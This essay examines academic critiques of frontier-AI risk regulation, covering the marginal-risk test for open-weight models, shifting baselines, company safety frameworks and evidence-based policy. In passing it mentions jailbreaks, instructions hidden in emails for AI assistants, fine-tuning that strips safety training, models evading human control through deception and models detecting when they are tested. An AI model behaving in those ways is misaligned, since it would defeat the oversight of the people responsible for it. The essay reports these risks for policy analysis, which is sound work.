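# Evidence-based AI policy, marginal risk and "normal technology": the academic case against frontier-risk agendas, and the replies

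## What frontier-risk agendas asked for, and who in the universities questioned them

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have argued over whether these models need their own rules. Supporters of such rules usually give priority to catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control, and want safeguards in place before the harm appears. Their programme of research and policy is the frontier-risk agenda. Its academic critics, many of them at Stanford and Princeton, have asked how much danger the models add beyond existing tools such as search engines, how much evidence a legislature needs before it imposes binding rules, and whether AI differs from earlier technologies as much as the agenda's supporters assume.

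### Weights, compute and uplift

Frontier models are a type of foundation model, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model responds to an input. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Or it can publish them, as Meta did with Llama 2, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Much of the dispute is about these open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that no developer can take published weights back or monitor what people do with them.

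Training also takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). Under a training-compute threshold, a developer has legal duties only if training a model takes more than a set number of these operations. The figure of 10²⁶ operations recurs in the documents of 2023.

Compute is a poor measure of harm, so researchers also try to measure uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. They usually set two groups the same task, giving one a model and the other only the internet. Researchers need the second group to see what the model adds. In October 2023 researchers at MIT reported on what a malicious user could learn from an open model about making pandemic pathogens, but they did not check what the same user could find online. In a 2024 article for Stanford's Institute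 for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Kapoor and colleagues contrast that work with follow-up studies by the RAND research institute and OpenAI, which made the comparison and found no significant advantage for the people with a model. The models tested were early ones, much weaker than those now on sale.

### What the agenda asked for in 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with the names of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement does not estimate the probability of extinction, explain how AI might cause it or propose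 any law. The organisers wanted to make the concern easier to voice and to show experts how many others shared it.

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a detailed programme for governments. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, though not every author endorsed every claim. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, a narrower definition than "the most capable" models. Their examples of such capabilities include letting a non-expert design and synthesise a biological weapon, and evading human control through deception. They conceded that no broadly capable model of the day appeared to have such capabilities, but argued for acting anyway because nobody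 could reliably predict which future model would.

One is that capabilities arrive unexpectedly. A model's average performance improves smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. The authors cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, while noting that other researchers dispute whether these jumps are real. The argument does not depend only on the jumps, because models also improve after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step gave better answers, and a model with a calculator or a search engine can do more than it can alone. A test on release day may therefore miss what the model will be able to do a year later.

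Deploying a model safely is also difficult. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. Even a perfectly obedient model would be hard to deploy safely, because advertisers and propagandists can both use its skill at writing persuasive text, and the developer often cannot tell which one is asking.

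The last problem is proliferation. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to build but very little to run, so far more people could misuse a model than could make one. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, whose weights Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied. Within a week users had posted the weights on public websites. In March a Stanford team used outputs from an OpenAI model to turn LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600, though later research suggests it fell well short of ChatGPT.

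The authors proposed a regime with three parts to address these problems: safety standards, information for regulators, and some way to make developers comply. Under the standards, a developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, bring in outside experts, and set the terms of release according to the results. In their examples, a chatbot that can manage elementary-school biology needs no special restriction. An assistant that helps to create vaccines, but can also predict which pathogens would escape them, should be released only with strong safeguards. If an assistant can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not deploy it and should consider deleting it. The developer would keep checking a model after release, perhaps with a light reassessment every three months.

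Regulators would get information through disclosure rules, audits and protected whistleblowers. The options for ensuring compliance range from voluntary certification to fines to a government licence, which a company would need before deploying a frontier model and possibly before developing one.

Most of this is process regulation, meaning rules on how developers document, test and report their work. Licensing is substantive regulation, because it governs what they may build or release. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and worried that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them and that industry could capture the regulator. Still,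 they concluded that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action".

They were no more certain about whom to regulate. One option was a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It is simple, developers know before training whether it applies to them, and only organisations with a great deal of money can reach it. But algorithms improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Someone could also take an open model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold and train it further.

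The same number appeared in federal policy three months later, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined by abilities much like those that worried Anderljung and colleagues: helping non-experts towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

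Until the Secretary set better criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. (At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.) Companies did not need permission to train or release a model. The order thus adopted the information-gathering part of the July programme but not licensing.

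President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the US Code notes on CustomsMobile, and a further order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review everything the government had done under it. The federal government returned to frontier models on 2 June 2026, with a softer approach, in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), also in the Federal Register. That order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, as the law firm McDermott explains in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

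### The Stanford and Princeton centres

Biden's order had also told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. In February 2024 the agency asked the public more than 50 questions. Academics from Stanford and Princeton had already written about the limits of licensing and had held a workshop on open models the previous September.

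Their main base at Stanford is HAI, the Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Fei-Fei Li, John Etchemendy, Chris Manning and James Landay founded in 2019. It funds research across the university, runs a boot camp on AI for congressional policymakers and publishes the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. In May 2026 HAI merged with Stanford's data science initiative and kept its name, with Landay as director (Stanford HAI, *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute*, 2026). Li, a computer scientist whose ImageNet database helped start modern deep learning, now advises Stanford's president on AI.

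Researchers at the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which is part of HAI, build open tools for training and evaluating foundation models. Percy Liang directs the center. According to his Stanford HAI profile, he is currently working to make language models more accessible through open source and easier to understand through benchmarks. His colleagues Rishi Bommasani, a senior research scholar at HAI, and Daniel Ho, a law professor and one of HAI's associate directors, are important to the policy argument.

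Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy belongs to both the engineering and public affairs schools, and its members study how digital technologies affect policy, markets and society. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who became known for his work on privacy and algorithmic fairness, became its director in July 2023 (Rouse, 2023, *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*). He still held the post in October 2026, when he was a guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). His most frequent co-author, Sayash Kapoor, was a graduate student at Princeton when the two began publishing on these questions.

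These researchers have a stake in the outcome, because nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful models, would directly affect their own work. Landay calls openness HAI's defining commitment and what separates universities from the frontier companies. Kapoor and colleagues argue that much research on the safety and inner workings of models requires the weights, and that scientists cannot reproduce a result once a company has retired the closed model behind it. Their stake makes these researchers well informed about the policy's drawbacks, but it is also a reason to check their estimates of its benefits.

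Views differ within both universities. The signatories of the extinction statement include Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who is now an associate director of HAI; Diyi Yang, a Stanford computer scientist; and Jaime Fernández Fisac, an engineer on the faculty list of Princeton Engineering's Center for Information Technology Policy.

### Three claims that people run together

Both admirers and opponents tend to treat the academic criticism as one position. It contains at least three, and they concern different things.

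Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search, and they offer a six-step framework for assessing it. By this standard, a model that recites facts about a pathogen that anyone can read on Wikipedia adds little risk. The test can also count against open models, which Kapoor and colleagues judged already posed considerable marginal risk through non-consensual deepfakes.

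Anderljung and colleagues agree with the principle. They wrote that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. The two camps disagree about which baseline to use, and about what a government should do about a model that can't be measured because it hasn't been built yet.

Evidence-based AI policy is the position that binding rules should rest on scientific evidence of risk, and that policy should help to produce that evidence. Bommasani and 19 co-authors, among them Li, Liang, Ho and Narayanan, argued for it in *Science* in 2025. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani asked for more openness from companies about how they reduce risk, incentives for outside testing before release, and legal protection for people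 who test models in good faith. A supporter of the July 2023 programme could accept nearly all of these proposals. Bommasani also acknowledged that people have used demands for evidence to block regulation in the past. The general principle does not settle how much evidence each kind of law should require.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the normal technology thesis in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They hold that AI affects society through slow deployment, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can keep it under control. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable.

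A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years can still insist that a bioweapons study include a comparison group with only internet access. A legislator with no opinion about the future of AI may want strong evidence because bad laws are hard to repeal. The normal technology thesis does not by itself rule out licences. Anderljung and colleagues chose air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents, and these are all normal industries that need government permission to operate.

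Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the extinction statement and later co-wrote both the marginal-risk paper and the *Science* article. Only Narayanan co-wrote those two and the normal technology essay. Kapoor co-wrote the essay and the marginal-risk paper, but not the *Science* article.

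## The marginal-risk test for openly released models

The marginal-risk test began as advice in a policy brief that Bommasani, Kapoor and eight colleagues published in December 2023. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on Openness in Artificial Intelligence, traces the six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to that brief. *On the Societal Impact*, which is longer than the brief, followed in February 2024 and had 25 authors from 16 organisations. Several worked for organisations that publish, host or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative. Like the universities, these organisations had something to lose from restrictions on open models.

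### What sets open models apart

Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. This gives it five properties. More people can get the model, because the developer can do little to enforce limits on who downloads it. Users can change it far more freely, by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data), compressing it or cutting parts out. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to an AI company. Finally, the developer can neither recall the weights nor monitor their use, and these two properties have worried policymakers most.

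Each property can help or harm. Fine-tuning lets a team adapt a model to a language its maker neglected, but it also lets people undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. This takes little skill or money, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions with every safeguard removed. By January 2024 OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, a closed model, and researchers had found that this could undo its safety training too.

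Kapoor and colleagues credit openness with spreading the power to decide what a model may say, speeding up innovation and science, making scrutiny easier and reducing dependence on a few suppliers. They qualify most of these benefits. Researchers who have the weights but not the training data cannot trace the source of a model's biases. Open developers rarely see users' conversations with their models, whereas closed companies use such conversations to improve their products. Training is still expensive, at about $6 million in rented computing for the Llama 2 models, so openness does not enable everyone to compete with Meta. The evidence was thin for the benefits as well as the risks, and they add that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented.

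### The six steps

The procedure draws on threat modelling in computer security, where engineers work out who might attack a system and how before deciding what to protect. An analyst examines one kind of misuse at a time.

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources and in what way. A lone hacker and a state agency will not go about it alike.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people already do without open models.
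3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical (spam filters) or legal (a ban on distributing certain images).
4. Give evidence of marginal risk. The analyst looks for something that existing tools cannot do, or for a way past defences that stop existing tools.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the new risk, bearing in mind that defenders adapt and can use AI themselves.
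6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

The third and fourth steps matter most for a threat such as phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. A model can write a more convincing email than many criminals can, but this adds little risk if the spam filter would catch the email either way.

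Kapoor and colleagues then picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and graded it on each step.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
| Malware | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
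| Disinformation | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | clear |
| Biological weapons | clear | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
| Voice-cloning scams | clear | partial | partial | partial | partial | clear |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | clear | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |

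Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and they were weakest on marginal risk. The disinformation study, for instance, showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it did not cover the cost of running fake accounts and dodging moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger. The biological study, the MIT work that lacked an internet comparison, also left out controls on raw materials and on machines that make DNA, which might stop an attacker who already had the information.

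The complete study first established a baseline by finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined. It then showed that most of those images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and that users had disabled its watermarks. Finally, it described the harm that more such images would do, including the extra work for police and moderators who must find the real children among the generated ones.

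Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Such a study cannot show, on its own, whether open models have increased the risk to society. The sample was small, the people who designed the test also chose and graded the studies, and a study could be included without comparing open models with anything else. So the table is good evidence of a gap in the research at the time, but it reveals little about the size of any risk.

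### One low risk and one considerable risk

To show the full procedure at work, Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers.

One example was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers had done this for years with free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. Defenders use the same tools, pay outsiders to report bugs, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose the whole system. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search. They also gave the closed ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 code with a recently disclosed flaw, and both spotted it. A criminal could therefore get similar help from a closed model, whose owner would struggle to tell the criminal from a security engineer asking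 the same question.

They judged the marginal risk low, on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become far better at finding and exploiting flaws, so anyone who repeats the analysis should start by checking those assumptions. They also warned that the result did not carry over to other kinds of cybercrime, such as writing malware, which need their own analysis.

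The other case was sexual imagery of real people, altered or generated without their consent. This harm is also old. People used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But with open models, someone could fine-tune a version to depict a particular person, and once that version was online, people with no technical skill could use it. Closed image generators can block such requests, but users of open ones easily get round the safeguards. News reports had already documented victims. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in this case and no easy defence.

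Even so, they did not recommend keeping image models closed. Many of these models run on an iPhone or a laptop and have already spread, so in their view nonproliferation is generally not feasible. They would target the versions built to make such images, and the images themselves, through takedowns and criminal law. They expected people to evade those measures too, on encrypted or anonymous services. So a large marginal risk does not justify restricting weights without evidence that the restriction would work.

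### What the test leaves out

The framework covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. Kapoor and colleagues name three further limits. It gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, or to account for the downsides of not releasing a model. It cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of. And it can show that model developers and social media platforms need to act together, but it cannot make them do so.

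The 2024 paper sets aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote, which is its largest omission for a reader worried about catastrophe. Evading human control was one of the capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate, so a low score on the paper's test does not address that part of the frontier-risk agenda.

Some people who worry about AI takeover have tried to weigh the risks and benefits of open models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on an online forum, argues that at the level of capability it considers, open models reduce the risk of losing control because researchers outside the companies can study their internals and the public learns what AI can do. Outsiders can also use them to make AI more capable, which the essay counts as a probable harm. On that view, openness could lower the risk of takeover now but raise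 the risk of misuse later, and a test of misuse alone would miss this tradeoff.

### How the baseline changes the answer

An analyst following the six steps still has to choose what to compare the model with. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several comparisons, including hypothetical ones, and the choice can change the result more than any fact about the model. Their paper has no formula, but a simple one captures the logic:

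Expected marginal harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − baseline success rate) × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, and each success costs the victims $1 million. They succeed 2% of the time using only web search, and 4% with a closed model, which refuses some requests and whose owner bans some accounts. The success rate is 5% with last year's open model and 6% with a new open model.

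| Baseline (invented numbers) | Difference in success rate | Expected marginal harm of the new model, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Web search (2%) | 4 percentage points | $40 million |
| Closed model (4%) | 2 percentage points | $20 million |
| Last year's open model (5%) | 1 percentage point | $10 million |

Although the new model is the same in every row, a critic of open release and the model's developer can truthfully give different figures for its marginal harm, $40 million and $10 million respectively.

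The closed-model figure is especially hard to pin down because it depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If criminals learn to bypass them and succeed 5.5% of the time, the open model's marginal harm falls to $5 million, even though the open model hasn't changed. Kapoor and colleagues warn more generally against assuming that a closed release is safe.

The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, but an easy tool may attract people who would never have tried before. Suppose the new model raises attempts from 1,000 to 1,500 a year. Successes rise from 20 with web search (2% of 1,000) to 90 with the model (6% of 1,500), and the marginal harm is $70 million instead of $40 million. Something like this happened with intimate imagery, which people could already produce in Photoshop if they had the skill and patience.

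Now let open models arrive once a year, with success rates of 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%. Compared with its predecessor, each adds $10 million. A regulator who permits any release that adds less than $15 million will permit all four, and together they add $40 million. After ten such releases the total is $100 million a year, and not one of them has failed the test. In symbols, with s₀ as the success rate before any of the models and sₙ as the rate after the last one:

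(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₀

Adding the steps together cancels the intermediate rates and leaves the total change from the starting point. Even a strict limit on each step therefore doesn't limit the total.

### The objection about shifting baselines

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, raise this objection against AI companies. A company can compare its new model with a world without modern AI, for example the technology of 2023, or with a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed the companies' safety policies and found that the companies were inconsistent about which comparison they meant. If companies gradually adopt the second comparison, each model can seem safe compared with the last while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

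*Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post from the newsletter The Real AI, extends the objection from successive models to rival companies. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total risk rises by 10%. A company can also split a step that looks too large into two smaller ones. The post compares AI developers to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that a second laboratory's equal carelessness would not excuse the first.

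A commenter on the post gave an example of how little risk each developer can seem to add. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone, and the first one built has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers. The third adds less than three percentage points, and because the three are identical, each can say the same about itself. Marginal calculations are especially misleading in this case because the developers could remove the danger only by all stopping together.

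The best reply is that different decisions need different baselines. Blocking one release prevents only the risk that release would add. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, blocking the new one achieves little, so last year's open model is the right comparison. An official deciding how much to spend on fraud prevention, or whether the whole series of releases has gone far enough, needs the web-search baseline because it shows how much the risk has changed since the first release.

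I find this persuasive, but it requires someone to track the combined risk, and a company assessing its own next model has little reason to. Chen and Alaga address this problem by recommending that developers say which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

### The US government adopts the test

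The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 comments on its questions about open weights. Most commenters who discussed the method wanted the agency to consider marginal risk. NTIA lists Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce, and Bommasani and colleagues among them. Many of these commenters had a commercial or professional interest in open models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which focuses on biological threats, also cited Kapoor's caution that marginal risk matters.

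NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines and smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. This test is stricter than choosing a single baseline. In the invented fraud example, only the last $10 million would meet all three conditions.

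NTIA included the third condition because restrictions on weights work best on models whose weights have not yet been released. The agency also saw how people might abuse the argument, and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

It concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It therefore advised the government to leave open models unrestricted for the time being and prepare to act. Officials would collect evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits, set thresholds for action in advance, and measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. If the risks grew, they could restrict access to models or take other measures.

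The report acknowledges a weakness in this plan, which is that researchers mostly study models already released, so their results are of little use for judging the next one. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after a developer had built or released the dangerous model. Even a perfect forecast of a model's performance would not settle whether to restrict it, because the agency considered it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits, in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). The lag between closed and open models partly addresses the problem. If open models reliably trail by a year, officials can look for dangers in the closed ones first, but only if they can test them properly and act within the year.

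### Companies compare themselves with their rivals

The same reasoning appears in some AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out what the companies will do as their models become more dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, counted thirteen organisations with such frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Markus Anderljung, first author of the July 2023 programme for regulating frontier models, co-wrote the brief. He and his colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general but object to using a competitor as the baseline.

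Some companies define danger partly by comparison with other tools. Amazon asks whether a model gives an attacker material help beyond public research or existing tools such as internet search. Microsoft compares its models with currently available tools, explicitly including open-weight models. Meta's threshold is the hardest to reach, because a model counts as "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that two equally dangerous models could each avoid the label because the other exists.

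Other companies use the comparison to decide how much protection a dangerous model needs. Anthropic's May 2025 policy said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause with more conditions. To lower its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it might adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different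 from those of public models with weaker security.

These clauses are reasonable only if a rival's dangerous model makes a company's own safeguards pointless. Williams and colleagues say that, for misuse, this would require criminals to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely. The argument for the clauses is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives people dangerous health advice, a second such chatbot reaches more people. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second with the same chance roughly doubles the total chance of an escape.

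The comparison is also hard to make. A company may struggle to measure even its own model's abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, for example, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's model, whose safeguards may be secret, is harder, and competition gives a company a strong incentive to judge in its own favour. Williams and colleagues warn that one careless developer could lead the rest to lower their safeguards at once, or that many small relaxations could build up unnoticed. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

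Other industries do use comparative tests. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. That baseline can only get safer over time, but a company's baseline can get more dangerous if the company measures itself against its most careless rival.

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models. Those included OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. The argument is reasonable, but a less capable open model can still add risk, because OpenAI can't monitor how people use gpt-oss or cut off a user, as it can with GPT-5.

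### The European code keeps a separate limit

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* concerns the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Under the chapter, a company need not protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal them.

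A company also has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For instance, it need not give outside evaluators free access or publish a summary of its risk report. But the company must know the reference model well, and that model must have passed the full risk assessment. A model that was already on the market when the chapter appeared can also serve as the reference if it meets the other conditions. A rival's model that failed the assessment would not qualify, which keeps the least careful developer from setting the baseline.

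Signatories must separately decide whether each model's risks are acceptable at all. They define levels of risk by what a model can do, add a margin for error, and hold the model back if the risks are too high. In the fraud example, this would be like capping the success rate itself at, say, 8%, which a series of one-point increases would eventually reach. Williams and colleagues think the AI Act still leaves it unclear whether a company may cite competitors' models in making this judgement.

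Official and corporate documents have taken up the comparison faster than researchers have carried it out. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. The framework keeps the marginal test and reserves the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed models. It also treats a comparison on release day as insufficient, because users can later remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it and because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

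## The demand for strong evidence before binding law

A comparison with search engines or older models can show how much danger a new model adds, but a legislature must still decide how sure it needs to be before it acts. On 24 September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and 15 other scholars, including Li, Liang, Ho, Narayanan and Song, wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". A California bill on frontier models was then awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, and he vetoed it five days later.

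### The standard of 2024

The scholars defined neither phrase. The most sensible reading is that a law needs more evidence the more it costs or forbids. A ban on releasing a model can lose a company its investment and deprive the public of a useful product, so it would need more evidence than a duty to publish test results, which commits a state to very little. The scholars feared that lawmakers who passed major legislation without clearly understanding the risks might do more harm than good.

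That fear makes sense even if the risks are large. If AI does make a biological attack more likely, lawmakers would still need to know which models help, and at which step, before choosing between limits on model weights, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and closer monitoring of users. A bad choice would impose costs on companies without removing the danger.

Most of the statement's five priorities are ways to get better evidence. The scholars wanted research on a wide range of risks, from discrimination and scams to biological attacks and "extreme risks", and wanted all of them assessed by marginal risk. They also wanted more transparency from developers, possibly with a register of capable models, but doubted that anyone knew which models the transparency rules should cover. President Biden's 2023 order and the EU's AI Act both used training compute thresholds to decide which models to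 cover, and the scholars saw "no solid evidence behind these numbers".

The third priority was an early-warning system, with laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities and reports of real misuse after release. The scholars wanted it as soon as possible because they expected much more powerful and risky models soon. The fourth priority was defence, through new methods of building safe AI and better protection for computer networks and other things AI might be used to attack. Finally, they wanted to bring together a field split between people who favour strong rules against extreme risks and people who want no rules at all.

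They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible future conditions with responses. For example, if tests showed that a model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen, the response might be to limit its release. People who disagree about whether this will happen could still agree in advance on what to do, which is the idea behind if-then commitments. They set four milestones: a list of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and the blueprint.

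The milestones had no dates. A lawmaker reading the statement in 2024 would have learned that a strict law required strong evidence, but not what evidence would be enough or what to do about models released in the meantime.

### What the *Science* article changed

All 17 scholars also co-wrote the *Science* article of July 2025, along with Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who had just worked on an expert report for Newsom. The article no longer called for a "high evidentiary standard". Instead, it acknowledged an evidence dilemma, in which early action on weak evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting may leave people exposed. It considered what governments could do to get the evidence sooner and made six recommendations.

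Under this proposal, governments would encourage companies to test models before release and to let outsiders test them too. Readers of the results should be able to find out how long the testers had, how much access they got, whether the developer paid them and whether they were free to publish bad news. Companies would also tell the public more about their safety practices. A 2024 index scored 14 major developers on transparency, and most did poorly on explaining how they reduce risk. All this information should reach the public as well as officials, because journalists, campaigners and academics are often the first to find a harm.

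The next two recommendations concern models already in use. The first is that governments collect reports of harm, as the US cybersecurity agency does for computer incidents. For AI, nobody had settled who must report what, or to whom. The second is that governments protect independent researchers. Measuring how easily criminals could misuse a model often requires getting round its safeguards, which breaks many companies' terms of service and can lead to a ban or legal action. The protection would cover researchers who follow agreed rules and disclose flaws responsibly.

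The fifth recommendation is to strengthen society's defences where the evidence supports it, for instance by regulating sellers of biological materials. Such defences are useful even if AI adds nothing to the threat. The sixth is to help scientists reach a consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has done for climate science.

The paper also gives two examples of industries that used demands for evidence to delay regulation, a danger the 2024 statement did not mention. Tobacco companies exploited inconclusive studies to exaggerate the uncertainty about smoking. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while their internal reports predicted severe harm. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that the point of producing evidence faster was to avoid being paralysed by the lack of it.

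The later paper moves from doubt about compute thresholds to practical advice. It advises lawmakers not to rely entirely on "fraught proxies" such as training compute or cost, and to specify how they will update whatever criteria they choose. It omits the 2024 plan's register of models and leaves protocols for matching evidence to responses for future work, noting that such protocols are common in fiscal policy and disaster planning.

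The later article is easier to defend because it proposes many measures that governments can take while the evidence is weak. Some of these would themselves be binding law, since companies that score poorly on transparency are unlikely to disclose more unless required to. But the article is less useful to a government deciding whether to block a particular release, and neither text specifies how much evidence would justify blocking one.

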